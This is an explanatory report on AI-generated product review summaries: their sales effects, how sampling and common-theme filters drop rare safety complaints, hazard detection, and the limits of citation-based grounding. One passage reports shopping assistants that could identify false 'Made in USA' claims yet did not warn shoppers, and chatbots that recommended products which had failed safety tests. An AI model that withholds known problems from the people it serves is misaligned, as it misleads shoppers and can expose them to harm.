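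Labels can also make people doubt true statements. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which labelling AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the false claims accompanying them, but also more sceptical of true ones. The same participants became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar "implied truth effect", in which putting a warning on some items makes the rest seem more credible. If this carries over to shopping, labelling an AI summary might make the fake reviews underneath it seem somewhat more credible.

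None of these studies tested product summaries, and the car experiment shows that a label's effect can depend heavily on the text below it. Labels that disclose a commercial motive address the problem more directly, but in the bookshop experiment even "Sponsored" tags did not significantly change what people chose.

### Did Amazon's summaries raise sales?

They probably did. Wang and Wang, in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, tracked 3,781 Amazon products from February 2023 to February 2024. About 40% of their data came from products that got a summary after the August launch, and the other products served as a comparison group. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in sales for products without a summary from the change for products with one:

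$$\text{effect} = \left(\bar{y}_{\text{after}} - \bar{y}_{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{summary}} - \left(\bar{y}_{\text{after}} - \bar{y}_{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{no summary}}$$

Here *ȳ* is the average logarithm of monthly sales, and the full model also adjusts for price and time on the market. The estimated effect was 0.145, or about a 16% increase in sales.

Amazon doesn't publish sales, so Wang and Wang estimated them from each product's sales rank, which adds some error. They also treat the choice of which products got a summary as close to random because sellers had no say in it. The bigger worry is that Amazon made that choice, and it may have started with products that were about to do well anyway. But the two groups had similar sales trends before the launch, and the estimate stayed at 12% to 13% when the researchers compared only closely matched products.

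The increase was about 18% for products that buyers can judge from their specifications and about 10% for products they have to try. It was also larger for products whose ratings varied more. Both patterns make sense if summaries save shoppers effort, since a clear list of features is most useful for a technical product or one that buyers disagree about.

Wang and Wang didn't measure whether the summaries were slanted, so we can't tell how much of their 16% came from fair summaries that saved shoppers time and how much from flattering ones that misled them. Zhai and Ching found that products with suspicious reviews gained more than others, which suggests some of the benefit went to the wrong sellers. But they leave the effect on shoppers' welfare to future research.

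We also know little about when a summary lowers sales, apart from the labelled balanced summaries in the car experiment. *In Summary* (Nguyen and Schneider, 2026) predicts that summaries work best when they cover what a shopper cares about and agree with the ratings and reviews around them, and that they can become counterproductive when they don't. It proposes experiments that vary the type of summary, the product and how well the reviews agree with the summary. If the prediction is right, a very flattering summary above a three-star rating could drive buyers away, which would naturally limit how much slant can raise sales.

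### Regret, returns and injuries

All these studies stop at or before the purchase. They don't measure how many buyers returned the product, regretted their choice or got hurt, so they can't show whether slanted summaries did any harm.

There is little evidence on whether review summaries lead shoppers to regret what they buy. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports a survey in which some shoppers regretted following AI advice on what to buy, but that concerns recommendations, not review summaries. Later ratings are an unreliable substitute for measuring regret, because summaries also change who writes reviews. *The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries led to fewer and shorter reviews with higher average ratings, and that strongly negative reviews became scarcer, especially for lower-status hotels. Average ratings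 can therefore rise even if guests' stays are no better. *Amplifying or Muting?* (Sun and Tong, 2026) instead found more reviews after the summaries appeared and no significant change in ratings.

An older experiment on fake reviews shows how researchers could measure bad purchases directly. According to Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022), 10,000 people in Britain each chose one of five identically priced products on a mock Amazon site. A consumer group had rated the products for quality, so the researchers knew which choices were mistakes. Fake written reviews made people 7 percentage points more likely to pick a faulty product.

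The same design would work for summaries. Shoppers could choose between five kettles, one of which has a dangerous plug, and the researchers would vary only whether that kettle's summary mentions the five reports. The experiments above reversed the tone of a whole summary or removed every weakness at once, so we can't use them to estimate how many people would still buy the kettle if they knew about the plug.

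Injuries would be harder to study, even in a very large experiment. On the car site, more than 150,000 users produced 547 sales. If those had been sales of our kettle, and one plug in 200 overheated, about three plugs would have overheated across all seven groups.

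## Why is safety evidence especially easy to lose?

Summarisers built around common themes tend to drop rare complaints. Dangerous faults are usually rare, but they matter because of how badly they can hurt someone.

A rare fault can matter more than a common one, as some made-up costs for our kettle show. About one buyer in five has a noisy kettle or a sticking lid, so if that causes $5 worth of annoyance, it costs the average buyer about $1. Half a per cent of plugs overheat, so if one in 50 of those starts a fire that does $100,000 of damage, fires cost the average buyer $10. On these figures the plug matters about ten times as much as the noise and the lid, although 39 times as many people complain about the latter. Other guesses would give another ratio.

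### How a sample misses all five reports

A summariser that recognises a theme only when at least 1% of reviews mention it would miss the problem with the kettle's plug, because only five reviews report it and the threshold would be ten.

Some summarisers, like Wayfair's, also read only a sample of the reviews. Suppose one picks 100 of the kettle's 1,000 reviews at random. The chance that it leaves out the first plug report is 900 in 1,000. If it does, 999 reviews remain, of which 899 will also be left out, so the chance that it misses the second report is 899 in 999, and so on:

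$$P(\text{miss all five}) = \frac{900}{1000} \times \frac{899}{999} \times \frac{898}{998} \times \frac{897}{997} \times \frac{896}{996} \approx 0.59$$

So the model never sees a plug report about 59% of the time. Here is the same calculation for other sample sizes:

| Reviews in the sample | No plug reports | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| 100 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
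| 200 | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| 450 | 5% | 21% | 74% |

The last column matters because a model may disregard a complaint that it sees only once. *SUMFORU* (Feng and Jiang, 2025) describes a summariser that tailors its text to a particular shopper. It reads at most 50 reviews per product, and its instructions tell the model to ignore isolated negatives "that appear only once". Applied to our 1,000 reviews, these two rules together would lose the plug about 98% of the time. The sample keeps the same mix of star ratings, but this doesn't help because it reduces the one-star reviews by the same proportion as the rest.

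(Their system also discards very short reviews, and favourable ones that nobody has voted helpful, before it takes the sample. That leaves a smaller pool, which improves the odds for a one-star plug report. A buyer who gave the kettle four stars and mentioned the hot plug in passing would probably drop out at this stage.)

Real hazards can be much rarer than the kettle's. Hisense recalled about 81,800 Babysense baby monitors after 11 reports of overheating or sparking, according to NTD's *Major Recalls Issued for Toys, Baby Products Sold Online*. That is one report for every 7,400 monitors. If buyers mentioned the fault in reviews at the same rate, a monitor with 1,000 reviews would have only about a one-in-eight chance of having a review that mentioned it. The true chance may be higher, because people who have had a fright are probably more likely than most to write a review. 41NBC's *RECALL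 WATCH LIST* describes a recall, with three reported incidents, of 70,000 teething toys whose strings could reach the back of a child's throat. No threshold based on common themes would pick up numbers this small.

### Do reviews contain early warnings?

Online reviews do contain safety evidence, though the best-known figure overstates how useful they are. Bhat and Culotta (2017), in *Identifying leading indicators of product recalls from online reviews*, built a program to find Amazon reviews of baby products that report a hazard. Such reviews are too rare to collect by labelling a random sample, so Bhat and Culotta took their examples of hazards from SaferProducts.gov, where the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the American regulator for household goods, publishes the public's reports of dangerous products. They used 2,010 of these reports, along with 20,000 five-star Amazon reviews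 as examples of harmless text.

The first version of the program treated "crib" and "Pampers" as signs of danger because parents had sent the regulator many complaints about cribs and nappies. To correct this, the researchers ran it over all 915,446 of their reviews and checked which words were still associated with a predicted hazard. It had flagged 29% of the reviews containing "very dangerous" but only 3% of those containing "crib", so they gave "very dangerous" much more weight and retrained the program.

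They tested the result on 448 reviews they had labelled by hand. It caught 83% of the hazard reports, and 86% of the reviews it flagged did report hazards. They also applied it to 86 products the CPSC had recalled. For 45% of these, it found a hazard report posted before the recall. In December 2010, for example, a buyer wrote that the front end of a stroller had collapsed. The recall for a breakable front wheel assembly came 592 days later.

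The 45% needs a comparison that the paper doesn't give. The program also flagged 1.2% of reviews for products that hadn't been recalled, and the recalled products had about 85 reviews each. At that rate, an ordinary product with 85 reviews would have at least one flagged review 64% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the recalled products had fewer than 85 reviews and the 45% counts only reviews from before the recall. Still, one flagged review is clearly weak evidence about a product.

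The rate of flagged reviews is somewhat more informative. It was 2.8% for recalled products, more than twice the rate for other products, although some of those reviews came after the recall and only warned people about it. I put more weight on individual cases, like the stroller, in which a buyer described the fault that later led to the recall.

Star ratings are a poor guide to safety, because a fault that affects a few buyers leaves the rest satisfied. The recalled products averaged 3.8 stars, compared with 4.1 for the others, and nearly half of the recalled products' reviews gave five stars.

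Reviews also describe hazards that the regulator may never hear about. For 2013, Bhat and Culotta's program flagged 2,840 reviews of baby products, while SaferProducts.gov published only 432 complaints about them. Some of the 2,840 will be false alarms, and SaferProducts.gov leaves out calls to the CPSC's hotline. Reviews appeared at once, whereas the median complaint took 30 days to reach the public website, partly because the CPSC checks each one and sends it to the manufacturer for comment.

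Other researchers have found hazard reports in reviews with varying success. Bleaney, Kuzyk and colleagues (2018), in *Auto-Detection of Safety Issues in Baby Products*, combined Amazon reviews with American and European safety notices. Of the 50 reviews their program ranked highest, 66% were genuine hazard reports. *Safety Concerns in Mobility-Assistive Products for Older Adults* found reports of injuries and worries in Amazon reviews of mobility aids, but cautions that its results indicate only that injuries occur, not how often, because people choose whether to write a review. *Foodborne Event Detection Based on Social Media Mining* lists a similar project that compared Amazon reviews of food with official recalls.

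### Warnings that vanish from descriptions

Manufacturers' descriptions contain safety evidence such as age limits, allergens and instructions for safe use. A model told to make a toy's description short and appealing may cut "not for children under three" because the warning is dull and makes the toy less attractive. That line could be the only indication that the toy has small parts, since descriptions, unlike sets of reviews, rarely repeat information.

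Information about recalls is even easier to lose. A recall usually comes after the seller has written the description and most buyers their reviews, so a summariser that reads only those texts can't mention it. Dangerous listings are not rare. According to Consumer Reports (2026), the CPSC sent online platforms nearly 90,000 takedown notices about hazardous products in 2025.

Most documented cases involve chatbots recommending products rather than shops rewriting descriptions. In October 2024, Meta's chatbot recommended a bassinet and a portable cot that had failed safety tests by the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE, which considered both a suffocation risk (CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*). The companies behind the products dispute the results and point to tests by other laboratories. The chatbot indicated that it had relied on retailers' websites, which are unlikely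 to mention the failed tests.

Which? had a similar experience with the free version of ChatGPT. Morgan reports in *AI told us to buy these 8 products* that ChatGPT suggested a child car seat that was the subject of a Which? safety alert. The seat had passed the legally required crash test but did badly in a tougher one. ChatGPT also recommended a smoke alarm that Which? had found slow to detect several kinds of fire, and described the list containing it as "ensuring safety and peace of mind".

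Those tests used old models, and the chatbots may never have seen the bad results. A newer test, Smarter Sorting's *How We Tested 5 AI Shopping Assistants Across 2,500 Interactions* (2026), asked about hazards directly. In January 2026, it put five questions about each of 100 products to assistants from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, including one that asked for the full ingredients and any that might be irritating, allergenic or regulated. Answers about the 50 products in safety-regulated categories were less complete than those about the other 50, and evaluators recorded a missing hazard together with vague regulatory information 190 times. Smarter Sorting sells product data, so it benefits if assistants look unreliable without such data.

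Shoppers don't usually ask about hazards, so an assistant also needs to raise them unprompted. Tou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had experts write 48 shopping questions for the *ShoppingComp* benchmark, each with a hidden danger, such as a plan to put a metal container in a microwave. An answer passes only if it recognises the danger and gives a suitable precaution. The ByteDance researchers concluded that every model they tested was far less reliable than humans on the benchmark's tasks, though companies have since released much stronger models.

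An AI shopping assistant can recognise a problem and still not warn shoppers about it. *False Made in USA Advertising Claims Linked to AI Shopping Chatbots* (2026), a page by The Lyon Firm, a law firm looking for clients, describes a July 2026 report from a centre at Columbia Law School. According to the page, the assistants on Amazon and Walmart could accurately identify false "Made in USA" claims but weren't helping shoppers spot them. Those claims concern a product's origin, not its safety, but an assistant could also fail to warn shoppers that a plug overheats.

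No regulator, court or news organisation appears to have traced an injury to an AI product summary. This is only weak reassurance, because someone whose kettle caught fire would probably blame the manufacturer and would have little reason to check what the summary left out.

### A separate check for hazards

Feng and Jiang propose a check that doesn't depend on the summariser. Fixed rules would search for safety keywords, and every shopper would see the resulting alerts, whatever their personalised summary contained. They suggest this particularly for accommodation and travel, but haven't built or tested it.

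Personalisation makes such a check more useful. SUMFORU learns to write about what a given shopper values, which can reveal complaints as well as hide them. For a shopper who wants a realistic wig, for example, the fully trained version reports the visible lace tracks that the untrained model left out. But a shopper who asks for a cheap, fast kettle is unlikely to mention fire safety, because people take it for granted.

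For our kettle, the check would have to read all 1,000 reviews before any filtering or sampling. It would then print an alert in fixed wording next to the summary, such as "Five reviewers report an overheating plug". The summariser wouldn't write this alert, so it couldn't soften the wording to "a few mention that the plug runs warm".

Keywords alone would work poorly for this. A buyer who writes that the plug "got too hot to touch" hasn't used the words "fire", "burn" or "dangerous", and adding "hot" to the list would flag many harmless kettle reviews. According to Bhat and Culotta, an earlier keyword search for toy injuries found only 16 in its top 100 reviews. Their own program did better but had trouble with reviews from buyers who sensed a danger without being hurt, as in all five of our plug reports. It also raised false alarms when buyers praised a product by describing the hazards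 of another one. A current language model would probably handle both cases better.

Checking for recalls is harder than it looks because someone has to match each notice to the right listing. When Bhat and Culotta matched recalls to Amazon products by name, they found 3,523 possible matches, but only 137 remained after a manual check. A marketplace could match recalls more reliably using barcodes and model numbers, where sellers supply them.

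### What would false alarms cost?

Because hazards are so rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Let *p* be the share of reviews that report a hazard, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless reviews that it flags by mistake. The share of its flags that are genuine is:

$$\frac{cp}{cp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose the detector catches 80% of hazard reports and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. For the kettle, *p* is 0.005, and the formula gives 0.29. The detector flags four of the five plug reports and about ten harmless reviews. A safe kettle with 1,000 reviews would also get about ten flags. If one flag were enough to trigger an alert, nearly every popular product would carry an alert, and shoppers would soon stop reading them.

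An operator could avoid much of this by requiring several reports of the same fault. Four of the flags on our kettle concern the plug, and the other ten are probably about different things. Requiring three matching reports would catch the plug fault and discard most of the noise, but not all of it, because a detector that misreads a phrase will misread it every time it appears.

Because the rule is sensitive enough to pick up reports from five honest buyers, a dishonest rival could also trigger an alert with three fake ones. Even if the shop accepts only verified purchases, buying three kettles at $20 each would cost the rival $60. Getting a false complaint into an ordinary Amazon summary would take many more reviews, judging by the 23 to 34 mentions that the least common keywords would have on a product this size.

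Fake evidence is also getting easier to make. Food Safety News' *AI being used to file fake food complaints, says Food Alert* (2026) reports that customers in Britain have used AI to make pictures of mould and undercooked meat when claiming refunds. A competitor could fake a picture of a scorched plug just as easily, so asking reviewers for a photograph would no longer do much to verify their claims.

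A false alert could seriously harm an honest seller. In a survey cited by EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility*, 50.9% of people who shop with AI said they had decided against a product because an assistant raised concerns. Sellers already complain about false criticism from assistants. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon's AI shopping assistant Rufus is often wrong* reports that one seller told Amazon that Rufus, its shopping assistant at the time, was giving shoppers "disparaging false info" about a product while praising competitors.

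Having a person check each alert would protect sellers, but people may buy the product before the check is finished. The delay could depend on the danger. A shop might show reports of fire or choking immediately, marked as unconfirmed and with the number of reviewers who made them, but hold back reports of a scratched finger until someone has read them. Official recalls can be shown as soon as the shop has matched the product, so they are the obvious place to start.

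Even a correct warning may not change what people do. *The Public Health Challenge of Consumer Non-Compliance to Toy Product Recalls* describes how poorly consumers respond to toy recalls. But to comply with a recall, people have to return, replace or repair something they already own, while shoppers who see an alert on a shopping page only have to pick a different product. Because that is much easier, they may be more likely to act on the alert, though nobody has yet tested such an alert beside an AI summary.

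The operator would also have to want the check to work. A shop that earns a commission on every kettle has a reason to demand ten matching reports instead of three. Feng and Jiang suggest having an independent company run the summariser, for example as a browser extension. An independent hazard check would remove the shop's influence over the threshold, but it would still depend on the shop for access to the reviews.

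## Does tying a summary to retrieved reviews keep it honest?

Tying a summary to retrieved reviews only partly keeps it honest. A model makes up less when it has to write from particular reviews and cite them, but it can cite ten happy buyers for every sentence and still not mention that the product's plug overheats.

Retrieval takes some building, so it's worth looking first at what cheaper methods achieve.

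### Cheaper fixes

Alessa and colleagues tried 15 ways of making summaries more faithful without retrieving anything. The simplest was to tell the model that it was an unbiased summariser and should not skip any part of the text or alter its sentiment. Another method split each review into three parts, summarised each part separately at equal length and joined the summaries. The researchers also tried changing the odds of particular words as the model wrote.

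Here are some of the results for Llama-3-8B on Amazon reviews. The framing-change rate is the share of summaries whose overall sentiment differs from the review's, and the primacy score is the share that lean towards the review's opening.

| Fix | Framing-change rate | Primacy score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Instruction to be unbiased | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Separate summary of each third | 15.1% | 15.1% |
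| Sentences shuffled before summarising | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Negative words made less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |

The best framing result, 13.6%, amounts to nine fewer changed summaries per 1,000, which could easily be luck. All 15 fixes made the primacy score worse.

Some of that rise may come from the set-up. Five quite different prompts produced almost the same scores, with framing change between 14.7% and 15.3% and primacy between 21.8% and 22.9%, so something the prompts had in common probably mattered more than their wording. The summaries also became closer in meaning to every part of the review, as they might if they were just longer.

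The fixes also worked differently on different models. All 15 lowered the framing-change rate for Phi-3 and raised it for Llama-3.2-3B. The instruction to be unbiased, for example, cut Phi-3's rate from 34.5% to 25.5% but raised Llama-3.2-3B's from 14.9% to 24.0%. An operator would have to repeat the tests on its own model, and probably again after each upgrade.

The fix with the lowest framing-change rate for Llama-3-8B multiplies the probability of negative words by 0.3 at each step. Since most Amazon reviews are positive, a model that leans positive will match their sentiment more often. But if "dangerous" is on the list of negative words, the model also becomes less likely to call a kettle dangerous. This is worrying because an operator could lower its framing-change rate while making its summaries worse at warning people.

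### How grounding works

*Grounding* means making the model write from retrieved source texts and checking each statement against them. A grounded summariser for reviews works roughly like this:

1. A program splits the reviews into single opinions. The kettle review that we followed through Amazon's system becomes two, "boils fast" and "the plug got too hot to touch when I boiled it twice in a row".
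2. A search program retrieves some of these opinions, either because they match a question or because many buyers share them.
3. The language model writes the summary from the retrieved opinions alone.
4. The software attaches to each statement the reviews it came from.
5. A second program checks whether those reviews support the statement, and the summariser deletes or rewrites any statement that fails.

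Engineers call the second and third steps *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The first step fixes one fault in Amazon's method, which counted the review about the plug only as praise for the kettle's speed. Splitting the review makes the complaint a separate item that a search can find.

The last step is harder than it looks because a review may support only part of a sentence. *Where did you get that?* (2025) has human judges label summary sentences as fully, partly or not supported, and warns them that a fluent sentence may differ from its source in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a review that mentions only the speed partly supports "Boils fast and stays quiet."

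Operators usually have another language model check whether a summary is faithful to the reviews, and these models can disagree. Feng and Jiang had two of them compare four versions of their personalised summariser for faithfulness. One ranked the fully trained version first and the other third.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Two measures describe how well the sources fit the text. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to:

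$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

*Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{all statements}}$$

Suppose a summary says that our kettle boils fast, pours well, costs little and is quiet. The first three statements each cite three reviews that agree. The fourth cites one review, which says only that the kettle looks nice. Nine of the ten citations support their statement, so precision is 90%. Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 75%.

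Citation recall covers only the statements already in a summary, so omitting a complaint can't lower it. The name can mislead because in most of computing, "recall" means how much of the relevant material a search has found.

### Systems built for reviews

*Attributable and Scalable Opinion Summarization* (Hosking, Tang and Lapata, 2023) describes an early system that shows the evidence for its summaries. The system sorts every review sentence into a tree, in which broad topics such as breakfast branch into narrower opinions. It then writes a summary sentence for each of the most crowded or distinctive branches, and the review sentences on that branch are the summary sentence's *evidence set*.

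The researchers had people check 150 of the system's sentences. Most of the evidence supported the sentence in 65% of cases for hotels and 57.3% for Amazon products. Some errors occurred because the system sometimes grouped sentences that looked alike but meant opposite things. For example, it put "The breakfast buffet was very good" on the same branch as a sentence saying that the buffet was not very good either, so a complaint can end up as evidence for praise.

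Hosking, Tang and Lapata's next system, HIRO, keeps the tree but passes the retrieved sentences to a language model, which writes the summary (*Hierarchical Indexing for Retrieval-Augmented Opinion Summarization*, 2024). An automatic checker found that 91.8% of HIRO's statements had at least one supporting sentence in the evidence, but only 28.4% had support from at least half of the evidence. The second figure may be too low, because the same checker gave the 2023 system 27.6%, less than half of what human judges had found, although the checker and the judges may have looked at different sentences.

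HIRO's most readable version is also the hardest to trace to its source reviews. When the model wrote each sentence from a single group of reviews, the source was clear. Readers preferred the summaries it wrote all at once, but nobody could tell for certain which group each sentence came from.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2025), in *OpinioRAG*, tested retrieval on a larger scale and measured praise and complaints separately. They collected about 1,500 Tripadvisor reviews for each of 500 hotels, along with the pros and cons that professional reviewers had listed after visiting the same hotels. For each pro or con, they gave the system a search term such as "room cleanliness". The system retrieved the five or ten best-matching sentences from guests' reviews, and a language model wrote a short verdict from them.

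Retrieval did help with complaints. Compared with giving GPT-4o-mini the reviews in bulk, it raised the overlap between the model's wording and the experts' cons from 19.0 to 30.6 on a scale of 100. The overlap with the experts' pros rose less, from 30.0 to 35.9.

But the system still matched the experts much less often on complaints than on praise. When the expert had listed a pro, the system's verdict was also positive 79% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the type of search. When the expert had listed a con, the verdict was negative only 45% to 58% of the time, even though the system had already been given the topic to look up. Of the models tested, Mistral-7B agreed with the experts most often about pros and least often about cons, as we would expect from a model that tends to write something positive whatever it reads.

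A less worrying explanation is that a professional may dislike a bathroom that most guests think is fine, in which case the verdict should follow the guests. About 88% of verdicts did match the majority view in the retrieved sentences. However, that figure combines praise and complaints, so the rate for complaints alone could be much lower. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

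### How often do the citations hold up?

The best evidence from a working shop comes from Amazon, where Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Before You Speak*, added citations to a shopping assistant that answers questions from product descriptions, reviews and customer Q&As. On real customer queries, telling the model to cite its sources raised the share of supported claims from 83.9% to 95.5%.

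The citation instruction also made the assistant more likely to admit when it lacked information. For 60 queries where the search had returned nothing relevant, every answer given with the instruction indicated that the information was missing. With a careful prompt that didn't ask for citations, only 36.7% of the answers were fully consistent with the product facts. This is a gain in honesty, and a shopper who asks about a plug is better off learning that the reviews don't mention it than getting a guess.

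The citations were less reliable than the text. Only 71% of them supported the sentence they were attached to, a measure close to citation precision. About 52% of sentences had at least one citation, and in half of those every citation was correct. So only about a quarter of all sentences had citations that were all correct, though some sentences, such as a polite closing line, don't need any. Many shoppers who clicked a citation to check a true claim would therefore have landed on a review that didn't confirm it.

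Results from 2026 come mostly from chatbots that search the web, where the sources are longer and more varied than reviews. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*. For the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time.

More searching lowered the share of a model's claims that its sources supported. For GPT-5.4, the share was 79% when it could search or open pages only twice and 17% when the limit was 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. A summariser that reads 1,000 reviews might have a similar problem, although Zeng and colleagues found only a small difference between giving their assistant 24 pieces of evidence and giving it five.

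These scores may be somewhat too low, because Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been intended to cover. Companies have also released stronger models since.

Invented sources are a smaller problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found made-up links in 4.8% of citations from models with web search and 10.7% of those from agents that write long research reports. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) puts the rate for chatbots at 1% to 2%. A shop can eliminate this error because its software can reject any citation that isn't on its list of reviews.

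### A perfect score for the wrong summary

Suppose that all of these problems go away, and every citation supports its statement. Here again is the selectively framed summary of our kettle:

> Customers like this kettle. It boils fast and pours well, and many call it good value.

Tying a summary to retrieved reviews doesn't ensure that it is representative. A grounded summariser could cite ten supporting reviews for each claim and score 100% on both citation precision and citation recall, even if the summary mentions no complaints. Grounding, like fact-checking, only tests whether the summary's claims are supported.

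To see the difference, we need to measure *coverage*, the share of the opinions in the sources that the summary expresses. The kettle's reviews contain three main kinds of praise (speed, pouring and price), two common complaints (noise and the lid) and one piece of safety evidence (the plug). Here is the coverage of three summaries from the start of this report:

| Summary | Praise | Complaints | Safety evidence |
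|---|---|---|---|
| Selectively framed | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Representative | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Representative, plus the plug | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

Citation scores could even favour the first summary. The representative summary says that about one in five buyers complain of the noise or the lid, and ten reviews can't prove that without a count of all 1,000. A strict checker that looks only at the cited reviews would mark this sentence, the most informative one, as unsupported. A summariser tuned to score well on that checker would learn to avoid proportions.

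Other automatic measures of support have similar flaws. Hosking and colleagues found that the sentence "The hotel was a building" scored 99.9% when used as the summary of every hotel in their data. A different measure counts how many reviews support each statement, so a warning about the plug scores very low because only five reviews in 1,000 support it.

The 2023 system shows how easily an operator could produce one-sided summaries with evidence attached. One setting makes it favour opinions typical of a chosen star rating. In Hosking and colleagues' examples, the five-star setting produces a summary that describes a great shuttle service, delicious food and a breathtaking view, while the one-star summary describes stained carpets, a filthy room and unhelpful staff. Each sentence in either summary comes from a group of similar review sentences, so each has an evidence set. The researchers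 offer the setting as a useful control, but a shop could leave it on five stars permanently.

### Retrieving complaints on purpose

A summariser that retrieves whatever is most popular, like the one Boytsov and colleagues built for Wayfair, will mostly retrieve praise and miss complaints about the kettle's plug.

HIRO uses a subtler rule, which also favours opinions that set a product apart from its rivals. It gives each opinion *q* this score:

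$$\text{score}(q) = t(q) \times \left(\frac{\alpha + T(q)}{\alpha + N}\right)^{-1}$$

Here *t(q)* is the share of this product's reviews that express the opinion, *N* is the number of products, and *T(q)* is the sum of that share over all products. The constant *α*, which Hosking and colleagues set to 6, limits how much weight an opinion gains from being unusual.

Suppose there are 100 kettles, and 60% of each kettle's reviews mention fast boiling. That opinion scores 0.96. The overheating plug appears in 0.5% of our kettle's reviews and in no others, so it scores 0.09. A dull remark that appears in 2% of every kettle's reviews scores 0.27. HIRO selects the eight highest-scoring groups, so on a product with many themes the plug would probably be left out.

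Setting *α* to zero would raise the plug's score to 100 and lower fast boiling to 1. But a single buyer's remark that the kettle resembles their aunt would also score 100 if nobody had said it about another kettle. The formula measures how common and how unusual an opinion is, but not whether it concerns something important, such as a burning hot plug.

A better approach is to retrieve praise, complaints and hazards separately and reserve places for each. If a summariser drew 20 of the kettle's reviews at random, it would get about 16 from satisfied buyers, four with ordinary complaints, and usually none about the plug. With separate searches, it could take ten opinions from the praise, ten from the complaints and every report of a hazard. Best Buy's system already separates praise from complaints.

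The star-rating setting in the 2023 system could help here too. An operator could run the system once for five stars and once for one star, then give both sets of opinions to the model. Nayeem and Rafiei also suggest using low ratings to find complaints. That would work well for the noisy kettle but less well for hazards, which also appear in favourable reviews.

A fixed set of questions would be more dependable for finding hazards. The summariser could search every product's reviews for anything that overheated, broke, leaked or hurt someone. Rarity matters much less here, because a good search for "overheating" should put the five plug reports at the top.

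When software retrieves compliments and complaints separately, it also has to give the model the totals for each across all the reviews. Otherwise, a model that receives ten of each may describe buyers as evenly divided, even if 80% of them are pleased. The software can also show those totals to shoppers.

### Starting from the reviews

A model may leave complaints out of its summary even when it is given them. The summariser therefore also needs a check that goes through each theme in the reviews and lists any that are missing from the finished summary.

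*PRAISE* (2025) describes a system that does something similar for product descriptions. It extracts factual statements from customer reviews, compares them with the seller's text, and labels each mismatch as missing, contradictory or partly matching. An operator could run the same comparison on a summary. For the selectively framed kettle text, the mismatches would include the noise, the lid and the plug.

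The list of missing items doesn't show which ones to add. For the representative summary, it would contain both the price and the plug, but only one of those needs to go in. Somebody has to write a rule that ranks them by how much they would matter to a buyer and how badly someone could get hurt.

The check also depends on which reviews the search retrieved. Zeng and colleagues measure how much of the retrieved evidence an answer cites, which was about 54% on real queries. This measure could reveal that a model had ignored a complaint, although it doesn't separate complaints from praise. But it covers only the evidence the search found. If the search missed the plug reports, an answer that left them out could still score 100%.

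Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, make the same point about AI agents that recommend products. Let *P* be the set of items that a search returns, and let *S* be the part of it that the agent goes on to use. Then

$$\text{coverage}(S) \leq \text{coverage}(P)$$

because choosing from a set can't add anything to it. When they reordered search results from two Chinese shopping sites in the best possible way, the features that the search had missed stayed missing. For our kettle, the check therefore has to read all 1,000 reviews, not just the retrieved ones.

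### When the operator picks the reviews

Even a thorough check covers only the reviews it receives. If the shop drops older reviews, including the five plug reports, the summariser will have no safety evidence to retrieve and the check won't detect the omission. Every citation will still be correct, and an outsider who tested only the summariser would find nothing wrong with it.

An operator can filter out important reviews without any bad intent. Feng and Jiang removed reviews of fewer than five words because they seldom contain much information. That is usually true, but the rule would also remove a review that said "Plug caught fire." An outside check would need the full set of reviews and a record of which ones the operator removed and why.

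Fake reviews also undermine grounding, because a paid review supports a statement as well as an honest one does. The fakes don't even need to contain information. Hou and colleagues took the product that a language model had ranked last in each of 20 categories and added a sentence of generic praise to some of its reviews. With both models they tested, the product rose higher as they changed more reviews. Such padding is hard to spot because honest reviews contain a lot of it too. In their sample, only about 20% of the text described or judged a specific feature.

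Their defence discards generic praise and merges repeated claims, so a hundred buyers saying the same thing count as one piece of evidence. This could help our kettle, since 800 compliments would no longer outweigh the claim that the plug overheats. But the method doesn't check whether a claim is true. If the seller paid 100 reviewers to write that the plug stays cool, the software would merge their reviews into one claim and set it beside the claim that the plug overheats. The summary might then report that opinions on the plug are mixed.

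## What should a summary tell readers about its evidence?

A product summary should state how many reviews it draws on, how many of them make each point, and which reviews the operator left out. The citations in a grounded summary don't provide this information, because they lead only to reviews that support the summary's claims.

An *evidence report* is a short note beside the summary that fills this gap. It could contain six items:

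| Item | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| How many reviews the summariser read, out of how many | A summary of a small or lopsided sample |
| The dates of those reviews | Praise or complaints about an older version of the product |
| How many reviews make each point | Rare opinions that seem common, and common ones that seem rare |
| What the operator filtered out, and why | Complaints that disappear before the model sees them |
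| Links to reviews on both sides | Claims that readers can't check |
| Any commercial tie between the operator and the seller | A motive that readers don't know about |

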